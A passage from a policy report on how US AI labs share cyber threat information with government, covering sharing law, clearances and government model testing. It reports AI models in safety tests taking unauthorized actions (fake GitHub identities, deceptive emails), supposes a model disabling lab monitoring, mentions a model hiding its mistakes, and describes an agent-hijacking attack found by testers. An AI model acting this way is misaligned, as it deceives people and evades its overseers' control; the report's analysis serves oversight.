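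IT-ISAC has an interest in the outcome, since a new center would compete with it for members and federal attention. Its argument is persuasive for attacks that use AI against hospitals or banks, because a hospital needs to know about attacks on hospitals whether or not the attacker used a chatbot. The argument is weaker for attacks on AI labs themselves. Someone who tries to steal model weights, or to copy a model through distillation, is attacking an industry with its own kind of property. By the logic of the existing centers, that industry could have a center too.

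The leading AI labs already have something close to an industry-run information sharing center. The Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that AI companies support, has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In *The AI Security Landscape*, its executive director, Meserole (2026), told a House subcommittee that all six had joined a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities specific to the most advanced models. If one lab blocks a foreign company that opened thousands of accounts to copy its model, the company may move to a rival lab. The rival could catch it sooner if the first lab described how the accounts behaved.

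A group of six should have less free riding than a center with hundreds of members, because each lab can see whether the others contribute. But a group this small also leaves gaps. Nvidia and xAI, which signed the White House accord in September 2026, were not among the six members Meserole listed in June. He also gave no figures for how much the members share, so outsiders can't tell how active the group is.

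Meserole advised Congress to build on existing channels, including the labs' separate arrangements with CAISI, because trust takes time to build. He also asked for clearer legal guidance. Antitrust law restricts what competitors may tell each other, and a technical description of a model's weakness might count as a controlled export if a foreign employee reads it. Labs also want to know when the public could demand to see information they gave to an agency. Meserole recommended focusing on useful warnings rather than volume, a sensible lesson from CISA's automated system.

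### A clearinghouse for software flaws

On July 14, 2026, the Trump administration opened Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI models discover. Trump had ordered it the month before in Executive Order 14409. Models such as Anthropic's Mythos can find flaws faster than software makers can fix them, and several people may find and report the same one. The clearinghouse is meant to sort these reports and get the most dangerous flaws fixed first. Participation is voluntary, and the clearinghouse cannot order a company to repair anything.

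A leaked threat indicator does limited harm because it describes an attack that has already begun, whereas a leaked report of an unfixed flaw shows hackers where to break in. Researchers who find a flaw therefore usually tell the software's maker privately and allow time for a repair before they publish, a practice called coordinated disclosure.

Gold Eagle adds a sorting stage to this practice. Reports arrive through VINCE, a platform that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs with federal funding. *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026) explains that software checks whether each flaw is real and removes duplicates, and that each qualifying report leads to a disclosure case on the platform. A White House official told reporters that engineers from government and industry then rank the flaws and work on repairs, according to The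 Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. At the launch, administrators were still building a way to share details of flaws without leaking them.

The Treasury Department houses the clearinghouse, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA. The directors of NSA and CISA are among the officials responsible for it, according to the law firm Steptoe (2026). SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that at the launch the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day. Treasury's role makes some sense because large banks were among the first users of Mythos. But security experts doubted that the department had the skills or relationships for the work, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability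 clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026).

The role of AI labs is less clear. Officials said Mythos would help look for flaws, and SC Media reported that Anthropic was expected to take part. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, did not say which AI developers were involved, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026).

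No public figures show how many flaws the clearinghouse has helped to fix. The White House (2026) said at the launch that the clearinghouse had already begun to receive and rank flaws, but it gave no numbers. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, urged officials to record a baseline at once, because otherwise nobody would know whether the clearinghouse had helped.

Moussouris thought that a central body could be valuable if it removed duplicates and sent fixes to everyone affected. She doubted that it could prevent wasted effort across the whole field, since coordination "only works on the people inside the tent". She also warned that the Carnegie Mellon team had too few analysts, so reports could wait for weeks or months. Such delays would be serious because the security company Mandiant found in March 2026 that fixes already arrived an average of seven days after hackers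 could exploit a flaw. A single database of unfixed flaws is also an attractive target for foreign hackers, who would otherwise have to break into many companies to collect them.

Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI coding company Corridor, thought the private sector was already doing the job well. IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation and the security firm Chainguard have started their own projects to coordinate fixes. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, said few researchers would report to the government's clearinghouse first, but it could handle flaws that need national coordination and tell companies what to do about them. Both men work for companies with a commercial interest in security services, but Lorenc's view also fits what each side knows. A software maker understands its own code best, while the government knows more about which industries foreign hackers plan to attack.

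GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* pointed out that companies also have to trust the clearinghouse enough to send it their findings. That trust depends partly on legal protection. The White House official told The Record that the clearinghouse depended on the 2015 sharing law, which was due to expire on September 30, 2026, and that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without renewal. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein, advised companies to check whether the law covered what they planned to share. If the law lapsed, they might have to rely on whatever protection the clearinghouse's contract terms offered.

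## Legal protection for firms that share information

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, on which the clearinghouse depends, reduces four legal risks of reporting an attack. A hospital chain that describes a break-in to the government and two rival chains faces all four. First, patients could sue if the report revealed their details, and a web-hosting firm could sue if the report wrongly blamed it. Second, antitrust officials could ask why competitors were exchanging confidential information. Third, a journalist could request the report under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives the public a right to see many federal records. Fourth, the chain's regulator could treat the report as evidence of careless security.

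### What a company may share

The 2015 sharing law covers threat indicators and defensive measures, and it defines indicators to include much more than technical traces. The U.S. Code (2024) defines an indicator as information "necessary to describe or identify" any of several things, including an attacker's probing of a network, a way past a security control, a weakness in software, a trick that leads an employee to let the attacker in, and the harm an incident causes. The list ends with "any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat", as long as no other law forbids disclosing it.

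A defensive measure is anything a company applies to a system to detect, prevent or reduce a threat, such as a rule that blocks mail from one server. Tools that damage or break into someone else's system without permission do not count, so the law does not protect a company that hacks back at its attacker.

Under the U.S. Code, a company may monitor its own network for threats and share what it finds "notwithstanding any other provision of law", which overrides privacy statutes that might otherwise prevent this. Before sharing, the company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. If hackers send a nurse a fake invoice, for example, her employer can leave the sender's address in its report because it is part of the attack, but must remove the name of a patient she mentioned in her reply. The company can check by hand or with software. Because the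 duty covers only what the company knows at the time, it does not necessarily lose the law's protection through an honest oversight.

Recipients must secure the indicators and obey any lawful limits the sender sets. This gives some legal weight to the Traffic Light Protocol labels that industry centers use.

### The approved channel

Companies can share information with each other by any route, but a company that reports to the government keeps its protection from lawsuits only if it uses a channel run by the Department of Homeland Security. The channel accepts reports by e-mail, web form or automated data transfer. The two exceptions are that a company may discuss with any federal agency an indicator it has already shared, and a regulated company may talk to its own federal regulator about a threat.

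The president can approve a second channel at another agency, but the law excludes the Defense Department, including NSA. This creates a legal risk for AI labs, because the June 2026 directive offers them help from NSA. A lab that calls NSA first about a break-in is probably sharing lawfully, but it may lose its protection from lawsuits over that call. If it files the indicators with Homeland Security and then calls NSA to discuss them, it should keep that protection. The Defense Department gets the indicators either way, because Homeland Security has to pass them on to it and other agencies.

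### Four protections and their limits

Courts must promptly dismiss any lawsuit against a company for monitoring its systems or sharing indicators in ways the law allows. The company does not have to show that it acted reasonably. But this protection covers only the monitoring and the sharing, so the hospital's patients could still sue over the theft of their records.

The antitrust exemption lets competitors exchange indicators and help each other investigate or stop an attack. They may not use it to exchange prices, customer lists or plans for future competition.

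Officials must withhold indicators from anyone who requests them under federal or state public-records laws, and a company that shares a trade secret with the government keeps its rights in it. An indicator can still become public in a criminal trial if the law requires its disclosure.

Finally, governments may not use the indicators to regulate a company's "lawful activities", including through enforcement. The U.S. Code makes an exception for writing cybersecurity rules. The hospital's regulator could not fine the chain based on its report, but it could cite many such reports when drafting a new password rule. It could also fine the chain for the same lapse if it found the evidence elsewhere. Police face fewer limits than regulators, because officials may use indicators to prosecute fraud, espionage and theft of trade secrets.

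The law also keeps sharing voluntary. Under the U.S. Code, agencies may not treat it as permission to require companies to share information, make contracts depend on sharing threat indicators, or withhold warnings from companies because they share no indicators. Other legal duties remain in force, such as defense contractors' duty to file reports within 72 hours.

### The older law on critical infrastructure

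The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 protects information "not customarily in the public domain" about the security of critical infrastructure, including security tests, risk audits and repair plans. A water company could use the act to give CISA an audit of every weak control system in its plants, even if the company had not been attacked.

The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 protects a document if the company volunteers it and attaches a statement claiming protection. Officials may not release the document under the Freedom of Information Act, and an official who knowingly leaks it can go to prison. Regulators and people who sue the company may not use it directly in a civil case without the company's written consent. The law has no expiry date.

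The protection for shared information doesn't stop a lawsuit, because a plaintiff can still use the same facts from another source. It also doesn't exempt competitors from antitrust law. An AI lab would also have trouble qualifying, because the protection depends on a link to "critical infrastructure", which federal law defines as systems whose loss would badly damage the country's security, economy or public health. A data center that runs a model for hospitals might qualify more easily than a research cluster that holds an unreleased one.

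### A worked example: a lab reports stolen weights

Suppose an AI lab discovers that an intruder stole a researcher's password with a fake login page and has been copying the weights of an unreleased model to a server abroad. The lab's security team drafts a report. Staff who searched the logs and the lab's safety files have added everything they found, whether or not it relates to the intrusion.

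| Item in the draft | Does the 2015 sharing law protect it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The server's address and the intruder's program | Yes | They identify "malicious cyber command and control" |
| The fake login page | Yes | It led a user "to unwittingly enable the defeat of a security control" |
| A statement that the intruder copied 60% of the weights | Yes | It is "a description of the information exfiltrated" |
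| The researcher's home phone number | No, and the lab must remove it | It has no direct connection to the threat |
| The model's ability to write attacks on hospital software | Partly, perhaps | It may describe "potential harm caused by an incident" |
| A test in which the model hid its mistakes | Probably not | It describes the model and not the intrusion |
| A customer's attempt to get help making a toxin | No | The customer attacked no information system |

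Information about the model's abilities is the hardest to classify. The lab can argue that the harm depends on what the thief can now do with the model, but the definition covers only information "necessary" to describe that harm. That would justify a sentence or two, and probably not the lab's full test results. Specific flaws that the model had found in hospital software would be easier to classify because each is itself a "security vulnerability", so the lab could send them to the clearinghouse.

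The law could also cover a safety failure that was part of the attack. If the model had switched off the lab's monitoring during the theft, the lab could describe that as an unauthorized action against the integrity of its systems. The definition of a threat refers to an "action" and does not require a human to take it.

Whether the law covers a customer's misuse depends on the target. Fake messages that a customer wrote with the model to fool bank employees would count as indicators, because they threaten the bank's systems. Distillation is less clear, because a customer who does it through an ordinary account may have only broken the lab's rules, and the law excludes conduct that "solely involves a violation of a consumer term of service". The exclusion might not apply if the customer used stolen accounts, or if the contract was with a business. Even then, the lab would have to explain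 how ordinary answers from its model harmed the security of a system. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat data, thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires. But he said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that Congress should still update them for distillation attacks.

The lab would do best to split its draft, sending the attack traces to Homeland Security and sharing the rest, if at all, under a separate confidentiality agreement. It could also warn rival labs about the server and the login page, but the antitrust exemption does not cover discussing future competitive plans, such as delaying the model's release.

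### Lapses and short extensions

Congress gave the 2015 sharing law a ten-year term and let it expire on September 30, 2025. Sharing remained legal, but companies could no longer count on the law's protections for new reports. Information they had shared earlier stayed protected under a clause in the U.S. Code. In *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* (2025), the law firm Mayer Brown warned of added legal uncertainty.

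A funding law in November 2025 restored the protections until January 30, 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*. They lapsed again for four days before another funding law extended them to September 30. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* that a third measure extended them to December 11, 2026. None of the extensions updated the law for AI.

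A long renewal has support in both parties. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that the House version of the annual defense bill would extend the law for ten years, but the Senate version would not. On November 1, 35 business groups asked Congress to adopt the House's extension, and senior cyber officials in the Trump administration also want a simple renewal. The obstacle is Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the law and wants any long renewal to include a ban on officials pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. His complaint is about past conduct by the agency CISA, not about threat sharing. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused him of confusing the agency with the law, which has the same initials.

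### Whether sharing fell

The lapses seem to have had little effect on companies that were already sharing. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", although the uncertainty may have discouraged new organizations from starting. In Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cuts Imperil Private Sector Cybersecurity Cooperation*, Errol Weiss, security chief of the health industry's information-sharing center, Health-ISAC, described a sharper decline, with fewer people taking part and fewer meetings with federal health and cybersecurity officials. But the article connected the decline to the administration's cuts at CISA, which would have hurt cooperation even if the law had never lapsed. Neither man gave counts, and both represent groups that depend on sharing.

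Legal protection alone is also not enough, since most non-federal participants left CISA's automated system while the law was fully in force. But a company's lawyers examine its first report most closely, so losing that protection may mainly harm newcomers, who are easy to miss because they don't appear in any records. AI labs that have not yet set up regular reporting are among these newcomers.

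In November 2026, a month before the protections were due to expire again, a federal AI task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

### The advisory councils

Companies also share information with officials in meetings, where they discuss threats and plan for emergencies. For nearly two decades they did this through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which the Department of Homeland Security established in a Federal Register notice, *Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council* (2006). Federal law normally requires committees that advise the government to open their meetings and records to the public. CIPAC was exempt, so a power company could describe a weakness to officials without disclosing it publicly.

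The department ended CIPAC in March 2025. The oil and gas industry then stopped giving the government its cyber working group's findings until the department could restore legal protection, according to FDD (2026). This is better evidence that companies respond to legal risk than anything from the lapses of the 2015 sharing law, because an entire industry stopped sharing specific information and made legal protection a condition for resuming.

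FDD noted that a department spokesperson denied in early 2026 that a replacement was close. At the end of June, the department announced the replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI).

Industry information-sharing centers quickly complained about ANCHOR-CI's terms. CIPAC had let executives discuss incidents as a group without antitrust or regulatory exposure, but the filing that created ANCHOR-CI omits those protections, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Jennifer Lyn Walker of WaterISAC, the water industry's center, called the change "concerning" at first sight in *CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration*, though she hoped the old level of cooperation would return.

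FDD, by contrast, considers CIPAC's legal protections intact under the new arrangement. The two sides may mean different things by protection. An exemption from open-meeting rules keeps a discussion private, but it does not by itself prevent an antitrust suit or stop a regulator from acting on what it hears. In its announcement, carried in HSToday's *CISA Announces New Advisory Council to Strengthen Partnerships and Secure Critical Infrastructure*, CISA gave only the general assurance that ANCHOR-CI "incorporates the best practices and lessons learned" from CIPAC. Until the department settles the point, a cautious company would limit what it says in these meetings and send its indicators through the approved channel.

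ANCHOR-CI also gives the government more control over who attends. Industries chose their own representatives under CIPAC, but now federal agencies can recommend members and the director of CISA makes the final decision. An AI lab that wanted a seat would need the director's approval.

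## Classified briefings and security clearances

The 2015 sharing law makes it safer for companies to tell officials about attacks. Officials have trouble warning companies, though, because much of what they know about foreign hackers is classified. For example, NSA might read a hacking group's messages and learn that the group plans to break into a chip designer through one of the designer's suppliers. If the designer immediately cut off that supplier, the hackers might guess that someone was reading their messages and switch to another system. NSA would then lose its view of the group's other plans.

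The government can share a classified warning with a company by writing an unclassified version, showing the classified version once to a few people, giving individual employees security clearances, or clearing the company itself. Companies that want regular access to the classified details generally have to wait longer and accept more obligations.

### Reports without the secrets

An analyst who prepares a releasable version of a classified report keeps what a firm needs to act, such as the address of a server used by hackers, and removes anything that would show how the government learned it. Intelligence officers call this version a tear line, because it once sat at the bottom of a paper report where a reader could tear it off. The agency that collected the intelligence normally has to approve the release. Readers need no clearance and have few duties beyond respecting any limits on sharing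 it.

In February 2013, President Barack Obama issued Executive Order 13636, which told agencies to promptly write unclassified reports when hackers were targeting a particular American organization. There is no standard time for producing one, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sharing Classified Cyber Threat Information With the Private Sector* (2018) described the process as slow and difficult. A warning can also lose its value in editing. A chip designer, for example, might be told only to review its suppliers, which it has heard many times before.

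Obama's order also opened a program called Enhanced Cybersecurity Services to every critical infrastructure sector (Federal Register, 2013). The government gives classified indicators to security providers, which use them to block malicious traffic for their customers, much as internet providers did in the 2011 Pentagon pilot. The customers never see the indicators. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the program grew slowly partly because this secrecy kept customers from finding out what their providers had blocked or why.

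### One-time readings

Officials can also share an urgent classified warning with people who have no clearance. They bring selected staff to a secure room, have them sign a secrecy agreement and brief them once. Under Executive Order 13526, which sets the main rules for classified information, an agency head can do this in an emergency to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. Officials can arrange a session within days. The staff get no access to later intelligence, but they must keep the information secret for as long as it stays classified.

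In early 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, Russian military hackers knocked much of Viasat's KA-SAT satellite network offline. US intelligence officials then briefed executives from other satellite companies through the Space Information Sharing and Analysis Center (Space ISAC) and gave a "significant number" of them temporary clearances, according to Via Satellite (2022). Kevin Coggins, a board member of the center, said officials had decided that these companies needed to know because they operated in space, even if they had no government contracts.

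Officials had done something similar for years before the temporary clearances that Coggins called unprecedented. Since the end of 2008, the government had brought chief executives of technology and defense companies to Washington two or three times a year and given them one-day top-secret clearances, according to NPR's *Cyber Briefings 'Scare The Bejeezus' Out Of CEOs* (2012).

### Clearing a person

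An employee who regularly needs classified warnings can get a personal clearance, but cannot apply for one on their own. A defense contractor's employee usually qualifies through the employer's classified work. The Department of Homeland Security has a separate program for people who run critical infrastructure, under a 2010 executive order.

Federal officials nominate candidates for that program. The nominator and candidate fill in a request form, and a central office processes the application for a Secret clearance, according to DHS's *Private Sector Clearance Program for Critical Infrastructure*. The earlier DHS *Privacy Impact Assessment* lists who qualifies: leaders of an industry sector, owners or senior officials authorized to change how infrastructure runs, and subject experts. An engineer who maintains the systems under attack would have to qualify as an expert.

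Investigators check the candidate's finances, foreign contacts and past conduct, and an official decides whether to grant the clearance. This usually takes months. A Top Secret clearance takes longer than a Secret one because investigators look into more of the person's life. Cleared employees sign a lifelong secrecy agreement, report certain foreign travel and contacts, and accept continuing checks. The clearance makes them eligible to see secrets at that level, but an official must still decide that they need a particular piece of information for their work.

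Agencies often classify intercepted communications as Top Secret, so a Secret clearance may not be enough for the most specific warnings, but it can provide context. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's page *Critical Infrastructure Intelligence Initiative (CI3)* advertised monthly Secret-level briefings that explained the intelligence behind public security alerts. Cleared infrastructure operators could watch by secure video at government centers around the country. The office has since archived the page, and the briefings may have ended.

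An AI lab could use the Homeland Security program without being critical infrastructure, but only at the secretary's discretion. The U.S. Code's *Clearances* provision requires the department to make the application process available to infrastructure owners, industry councils, sharing organizations and "any other person that the Secretary determines appropriate". In *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Jacob Wentz proposed designating the leading AI companies as critical infrastructure, which he expected to extend federal threat intelligence to them. Designation would give a lab's staff a firmer claim to apply, though they would still have to pass the checks.

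### Clearing a company

A personal clearance lets an employee hear classified information but not take it back to an ordinary office. A company needs a facility clearance to do classified work. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) runs the largest clearance program for companies, under rules in 32 CFR part 117.

A federal agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor the company and show that the company has a legitimate need for classified information. *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a post on a job board for cleared workers, lists the lack of an obvious need among the five main reasons DCSA rejects requests. This is a problem for AI labs that want warnings about hackers but have no classified contract, because the system is built around government contracts and protecting a lab's own commercial technology does not fit easily into it.

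Once DCSA accepts the sponsorship, the company has 20 days to upload its documents, including a security agreement with the Defense Department and a certificate about foreign interests. Its key managers have until day 45 to submit their own clearance applications, according to *Getting a Facility Clearance & Considering FOCI* (Kitzman, 2025), a briefing by a DCSA official. The company can receive its clearance only after its key managers hold clearances at least as high, according to Cooley GO's *Facility Security Clearance Basics*.

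The government has no matching deadline. DCSA says it cannot give a timeline "due to many variables". OpenAI (2025) told the White House that the process can take a year or longer. A company that finished its paperwork on day 45 and received its clearance after exactly a year would have spent almost 90% of that time waiting for the government.

According to Kitzman, the duties that continue after approval include security reviews, continuous monitoring and reports from the company when its circumstances change. Storing classified documents on site requires further approval, so some cleared companies send their staff to government buildings to read them.

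### Foreign ownership

A company that meets every other condition for a clearance can still fail because of its investors. DCSA checks for foreign ownership, control or influence, which exists when a foreign interest has the power, "whether or not exercised", to affect the company's management in a way that could expose classified information or harm classified work. That power can come from shares, contracts or other arrangements.

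Companies report their foreign ties on Standard Form 328. The February 2026 version has nine questions, and a "yes" to any of them opens a review, according to Jones's *FOCI and the SF-328*. A company may hire people during the review, but the new hires can't see classified material. DCSA asks for a chart of every American and foreign parent company and the share each owns, according to its *Mitigation Process*.

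Reviewers also consider which country the investor comes from, whether that country has spied on American targets, what secrets the company would handle and whether the two governments have a security agreement. A stake held by a British pension fund would therefore worry DCSA less than an equal stake held by a Chinese state fund.

The rules offer several remedies short of selling the foreign stake.

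| Foreign investor's position | Usual remedy | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Owns shares but cannot choose a director | Board resolution | The board formally bars the investor from classified information |
| Can choose a director but does not control the company | Security control agreement | Cleared American directors oversee security, and the investor keeps its seat |
| Controls the company | Special security agreement | The investor keeps a role on the board under closer oversight, and the most sensitive secrets may require extra approval |
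| Controls a company that needs the most sensitive secrets | Proxy agreement or voting trust | Approved US citizens cast the owner's votes |

For example, if a foreign government's investment fund owned 8% of a lab's shares and had no right to choose a director, a board resolution might be enough to address the foreign ownership. If the same government also owned the data centers where the lab trained its models, DCSA could ask whether the lease gave the government influence that the shares did not. The lab might then have to change the lease or show that it could move its work elsewhere.

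Under a provision Congress passed for fiscal year 2020, the Defense Department reviews the ownership of companies that hold or seek defense contracts worth more than $5 million, not just those seeking facility clearances. Commercial contracts are exempt, according to Kitzman. A lab might therefore avoid this review if it sells the military its standard product, but might still face it if it builds a custom model.

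The Council on Foreign Relations proposed separate clearance rules for companies outside the defense industry, because many infrastructure firms have foreign owners and many chief executives refuse background checks. Under the proposal, a company could get a clearance even if its chief executive and directors had none or were not US citizens. The rules would also make it easier to clear companies with global investors and leaders, so officials would have to rely more on the people who handled the secrets.

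### Acting on a secret warning

Suppose a lab's security chief has a Secret clearance and learns at a briefing that foreign hackers are using an unpublished flaw in the lab's network equipment. The engineers who maintain the equipment have no clearances. She could tell them to replace it by Friday, but they might reasonably object to shutting down a training run without being told why. She could ask the agency for a version they are allowed to read, but she would have to wait for approval. Clearing the engineers would take months, so it would help only with a later attack. FDD (2019) therefore recommended clearing selected company staff before a crisis.

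Coggins compared the problem to a neighborhood watch whose best observers cannot say what they have seen. The government can advise people to put a deadlock on the front door, he said, "but I can't tell them why". Such advice may be enough when the action is cheap. When it costs a company millions of dollars, managers usually want to weigh the threat against the expense, and secrecy makes it hard for them to explain the decision to colleagues.

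The Viasat briefing shows how a classified session can miss people who need to act. The security firm SentinelOne found that the malicious program was "generic and reusable", so it could threaten many kinds of equipment outside the satellite industry, but the owners of that equipment were not at the briefing. Niv David of the telecommunications company Ericsson said at a conference panel on the briefing, "If it's classified, it isn't sharing". His criticism is weaker for attacks that only secret intelligence can reveal, because the alternative may be no warning at all. In the Viasat case, however, SentinelOne's analysis of the program could reach every potential victim.

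Intelligence can also arrive late, as some signatures did in the Pentagon's 2011 pilot, or miss the threats that companies face. The Council on Foreign Relations reported that companies often considered classified briefings irrelevant, because the hackers who target government agencies may not be the ones who target private infrastructure. Hackers can also change servers many times between monthly briefings, so these briefings are better suited to explaining a group's goals than to helping a company block a current attack.

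A 2010 briefing for computer makers had a better result. US officials told chief executives from companies including Dell and Hewlett-Packard, "We can turn your computer into a brick." An attacker could make a machine useless by altering its firmware, the basic software that controls the hardware. The manufacturers already knew about the design flaw but had not realized that an attacker could use it this way. They changed the design, according to NPR, which relied on people who attended the meeting.

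The classified information was easier to act on in this case because the executives had authority over the product, their engineers already understood the flaw, and the executives could order a repair without revealing how the government knew the flaw was dangerous. The result shows that a briefing can make a company treat a known problem as urgent, but not that the flaw would otherwise have led to an attack.

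Officials sometimes hold briefings partly to win support for their policies. In 2022 the Biden administration arranged classified sessions for aviation executives as it pressed infrastructure companies to spend more on security. Anne Neuberger, a White House cyber official, hoped for a "reasonable compromise once everyone is working off the same intelligence", according to Industrial Cyber's *Biden administration plans classified cybersecurity briefings with executives from aviation sector*. Shared evidence can settle disagreements about the threat, but executives cannot easily have outside experts check the intelligence, so they have to trust the officials who selected it.

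### What AI labs have requested

Two AI labs asked for better access in March 2025, when the White House invited proposals for its AI Action Plan. Anthropic (2025) requested classified and unclassified channels between the labs and US intelligence agencies for sharing reports of foreign actors misusing models, as well as ordinary hacking warnings. It also asked the government to speed up clearances for industry professionals and to work with the labs and allied intelligence agencies to monitor rivals' capabilities.

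OpenAI asked for classified threat intelligence too, through a single "front door" to the government that the Commerce Department would oversee. It also asked for faster facility clearances, for a more commercial reason. It wanted to build custom models trained on classified data, and said labs needed the clearances to work directly with national security agencies. OpenAI also proposed that companies joining the voluntary partnership receive relief from state AI laws, which would have taken the exchange well beyond help with security.

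The White House published the plan that July, and Anthropic welcomed it in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, saying that many of the recommendations reflected Anthropic's submission. In the June 2026 directive, President Trump went further on two of the labs' concerns by offering threat intelligence and help with vetting staff. However, that help could mean advice on a lab's own background checks and would not necessarily lead to a clearance.

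### NSA's AI center

The National Security Agency (NSA) set up its AI Security Center in 2023 to bring together its scattered work on AI security. According to the U.S. Army's *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency*, the center was to develop good practices, tests and ways to assess risk for military agencies and contractors. It is part of NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. In 2024, the head of the Collaboration Center discussed the agency's early AI partnerships with The Washington Times, saying that NSA would choose companies by their likely effect on national security and hoped to publish joint warnings with them.

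NSA appears to have renamed its AI Security Center the Super Intelligence Security Center in October 2026. The agency's website menu used the old name around the start of the month, and an NSA (2026) press release used the new one on October 20. The release announced guidance, written with CAISI, CISA and others, on incidents in which AI agents take significant actions that their users did not intend, such as copying data to an unauthorized system. The guidance has 10 recommended practices, and labs can read it without a clearance.

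The center's place in the agency may change. In September 2026, anonymous sources said that NSA was reorganizing around five centers, including one for AI, according to *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026). They did not know what would happen to the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. In early December, NSA's website still listed that center, with the Super Intelligence Security Center under it.

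### What labs are known to receive

Labs have described their sales to national security agencies more openly than any intelligence they receive. In June 2025, Anthropic said that agencies were using its Claude Gov models in classified settings (The Washington Times, 2025). That same week, Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of federal partnerships, said she was working on projects with the Pentagon and intelligence agencies (The Washington Times, 2025, in a separate report). Four AI companies signed Defense Department contracts the following month, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026).

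These deals do not show that the labs receive classified warnings. Government employees or a cleared contractor can run a model on a secret network without telling its developer what they use it for. Some lab staff probably need clearances to support such a system, but their access would cover that work and not necessarily intelligence about hackers targeting the lab. None of the companies' statements described here gives the number of employees with clearances.

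The clearest official confirmation of a two-way exchange came on December 2, 2026, in a joint statement by NSA, CISA and the national cyber director's office. The agencies said AI companies had disclosed sensitive discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. They said they had consulted the companies in judging how serious the threat was, and they promised closer cooperation. The statement does not confirm that the government shared classified intelligence with the companies.

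Accounts of private meetings are weaker evidence. Cilluffo's *Director's note* cites a 2026 Politico report that technology companies were quietly meeting White House officials about AI and cybersecurity, particularly Anthropic's Mythos model. These meetings could have included classified material, but the companies could just as easily have been explaining their own models. Personal ties are similarly hard to interpret. Paul Nakasone, who led NSA when it founded the AI center, joined OpenAI's board in 2024 after leaving the agency, but the head of the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center said her team had not dealt with him as a board member.

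## Government testing of unreleased AI models

It is hard to tell whether AI labs receive classified warnings, but two labs have described in detail what they get when governments test their models. The lab lets officials use a model, often before its release, and the officials tell the lab what they got it to do.

### Agreements with the Commerce Department

In August 2024 the AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department testing center created by the Biden administration, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to MeriTalk. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and renegotiated both agreements to suit its priorities. On May 5, 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Meta, which also builds advanced models, was not among the five companies.

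By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. That is about two a month since the first agreements. The total also includes tests of models already on sale, and NIST gave no breakdown.

Labs often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. A released model normally refuses to write a program that attacks a hospital's network, and a tester who sees only the refusal can't tell whether the model could have written it. Testers use the version with weakened or no safeguards to find out what the model can do, then test the protected version to find out how much work an outsider would have to do to get the same help.

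The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, so officials can use secret test questions without showing them to the lab. Experts from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

Testing a model with some safeguards off can be dangerous. In hacking tests in July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute, the counterpart of CAISI, gave models internet access and turned off some safety filters. Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, 17 of them by Mythos 5, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). The models created fake identities on the software site GitHub and sent deceptive emails to people who maintain software there. The institute traced the 19 actions to a few connected behaviors and began building tighter network controls.

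### What the testers found

The most detailed public results date from 2025. That July, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate websites and software for its user, and found two previously unknown flaws that could sometimes have let an attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI first thought the flaws were useless to attackers because the product's defenses seemed to block them. Its testers then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent itself, which worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

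CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent but attacked the released version. The case is therefore good evidence that the government's testers are skilled, but weaker evidence that testing before release is useful.

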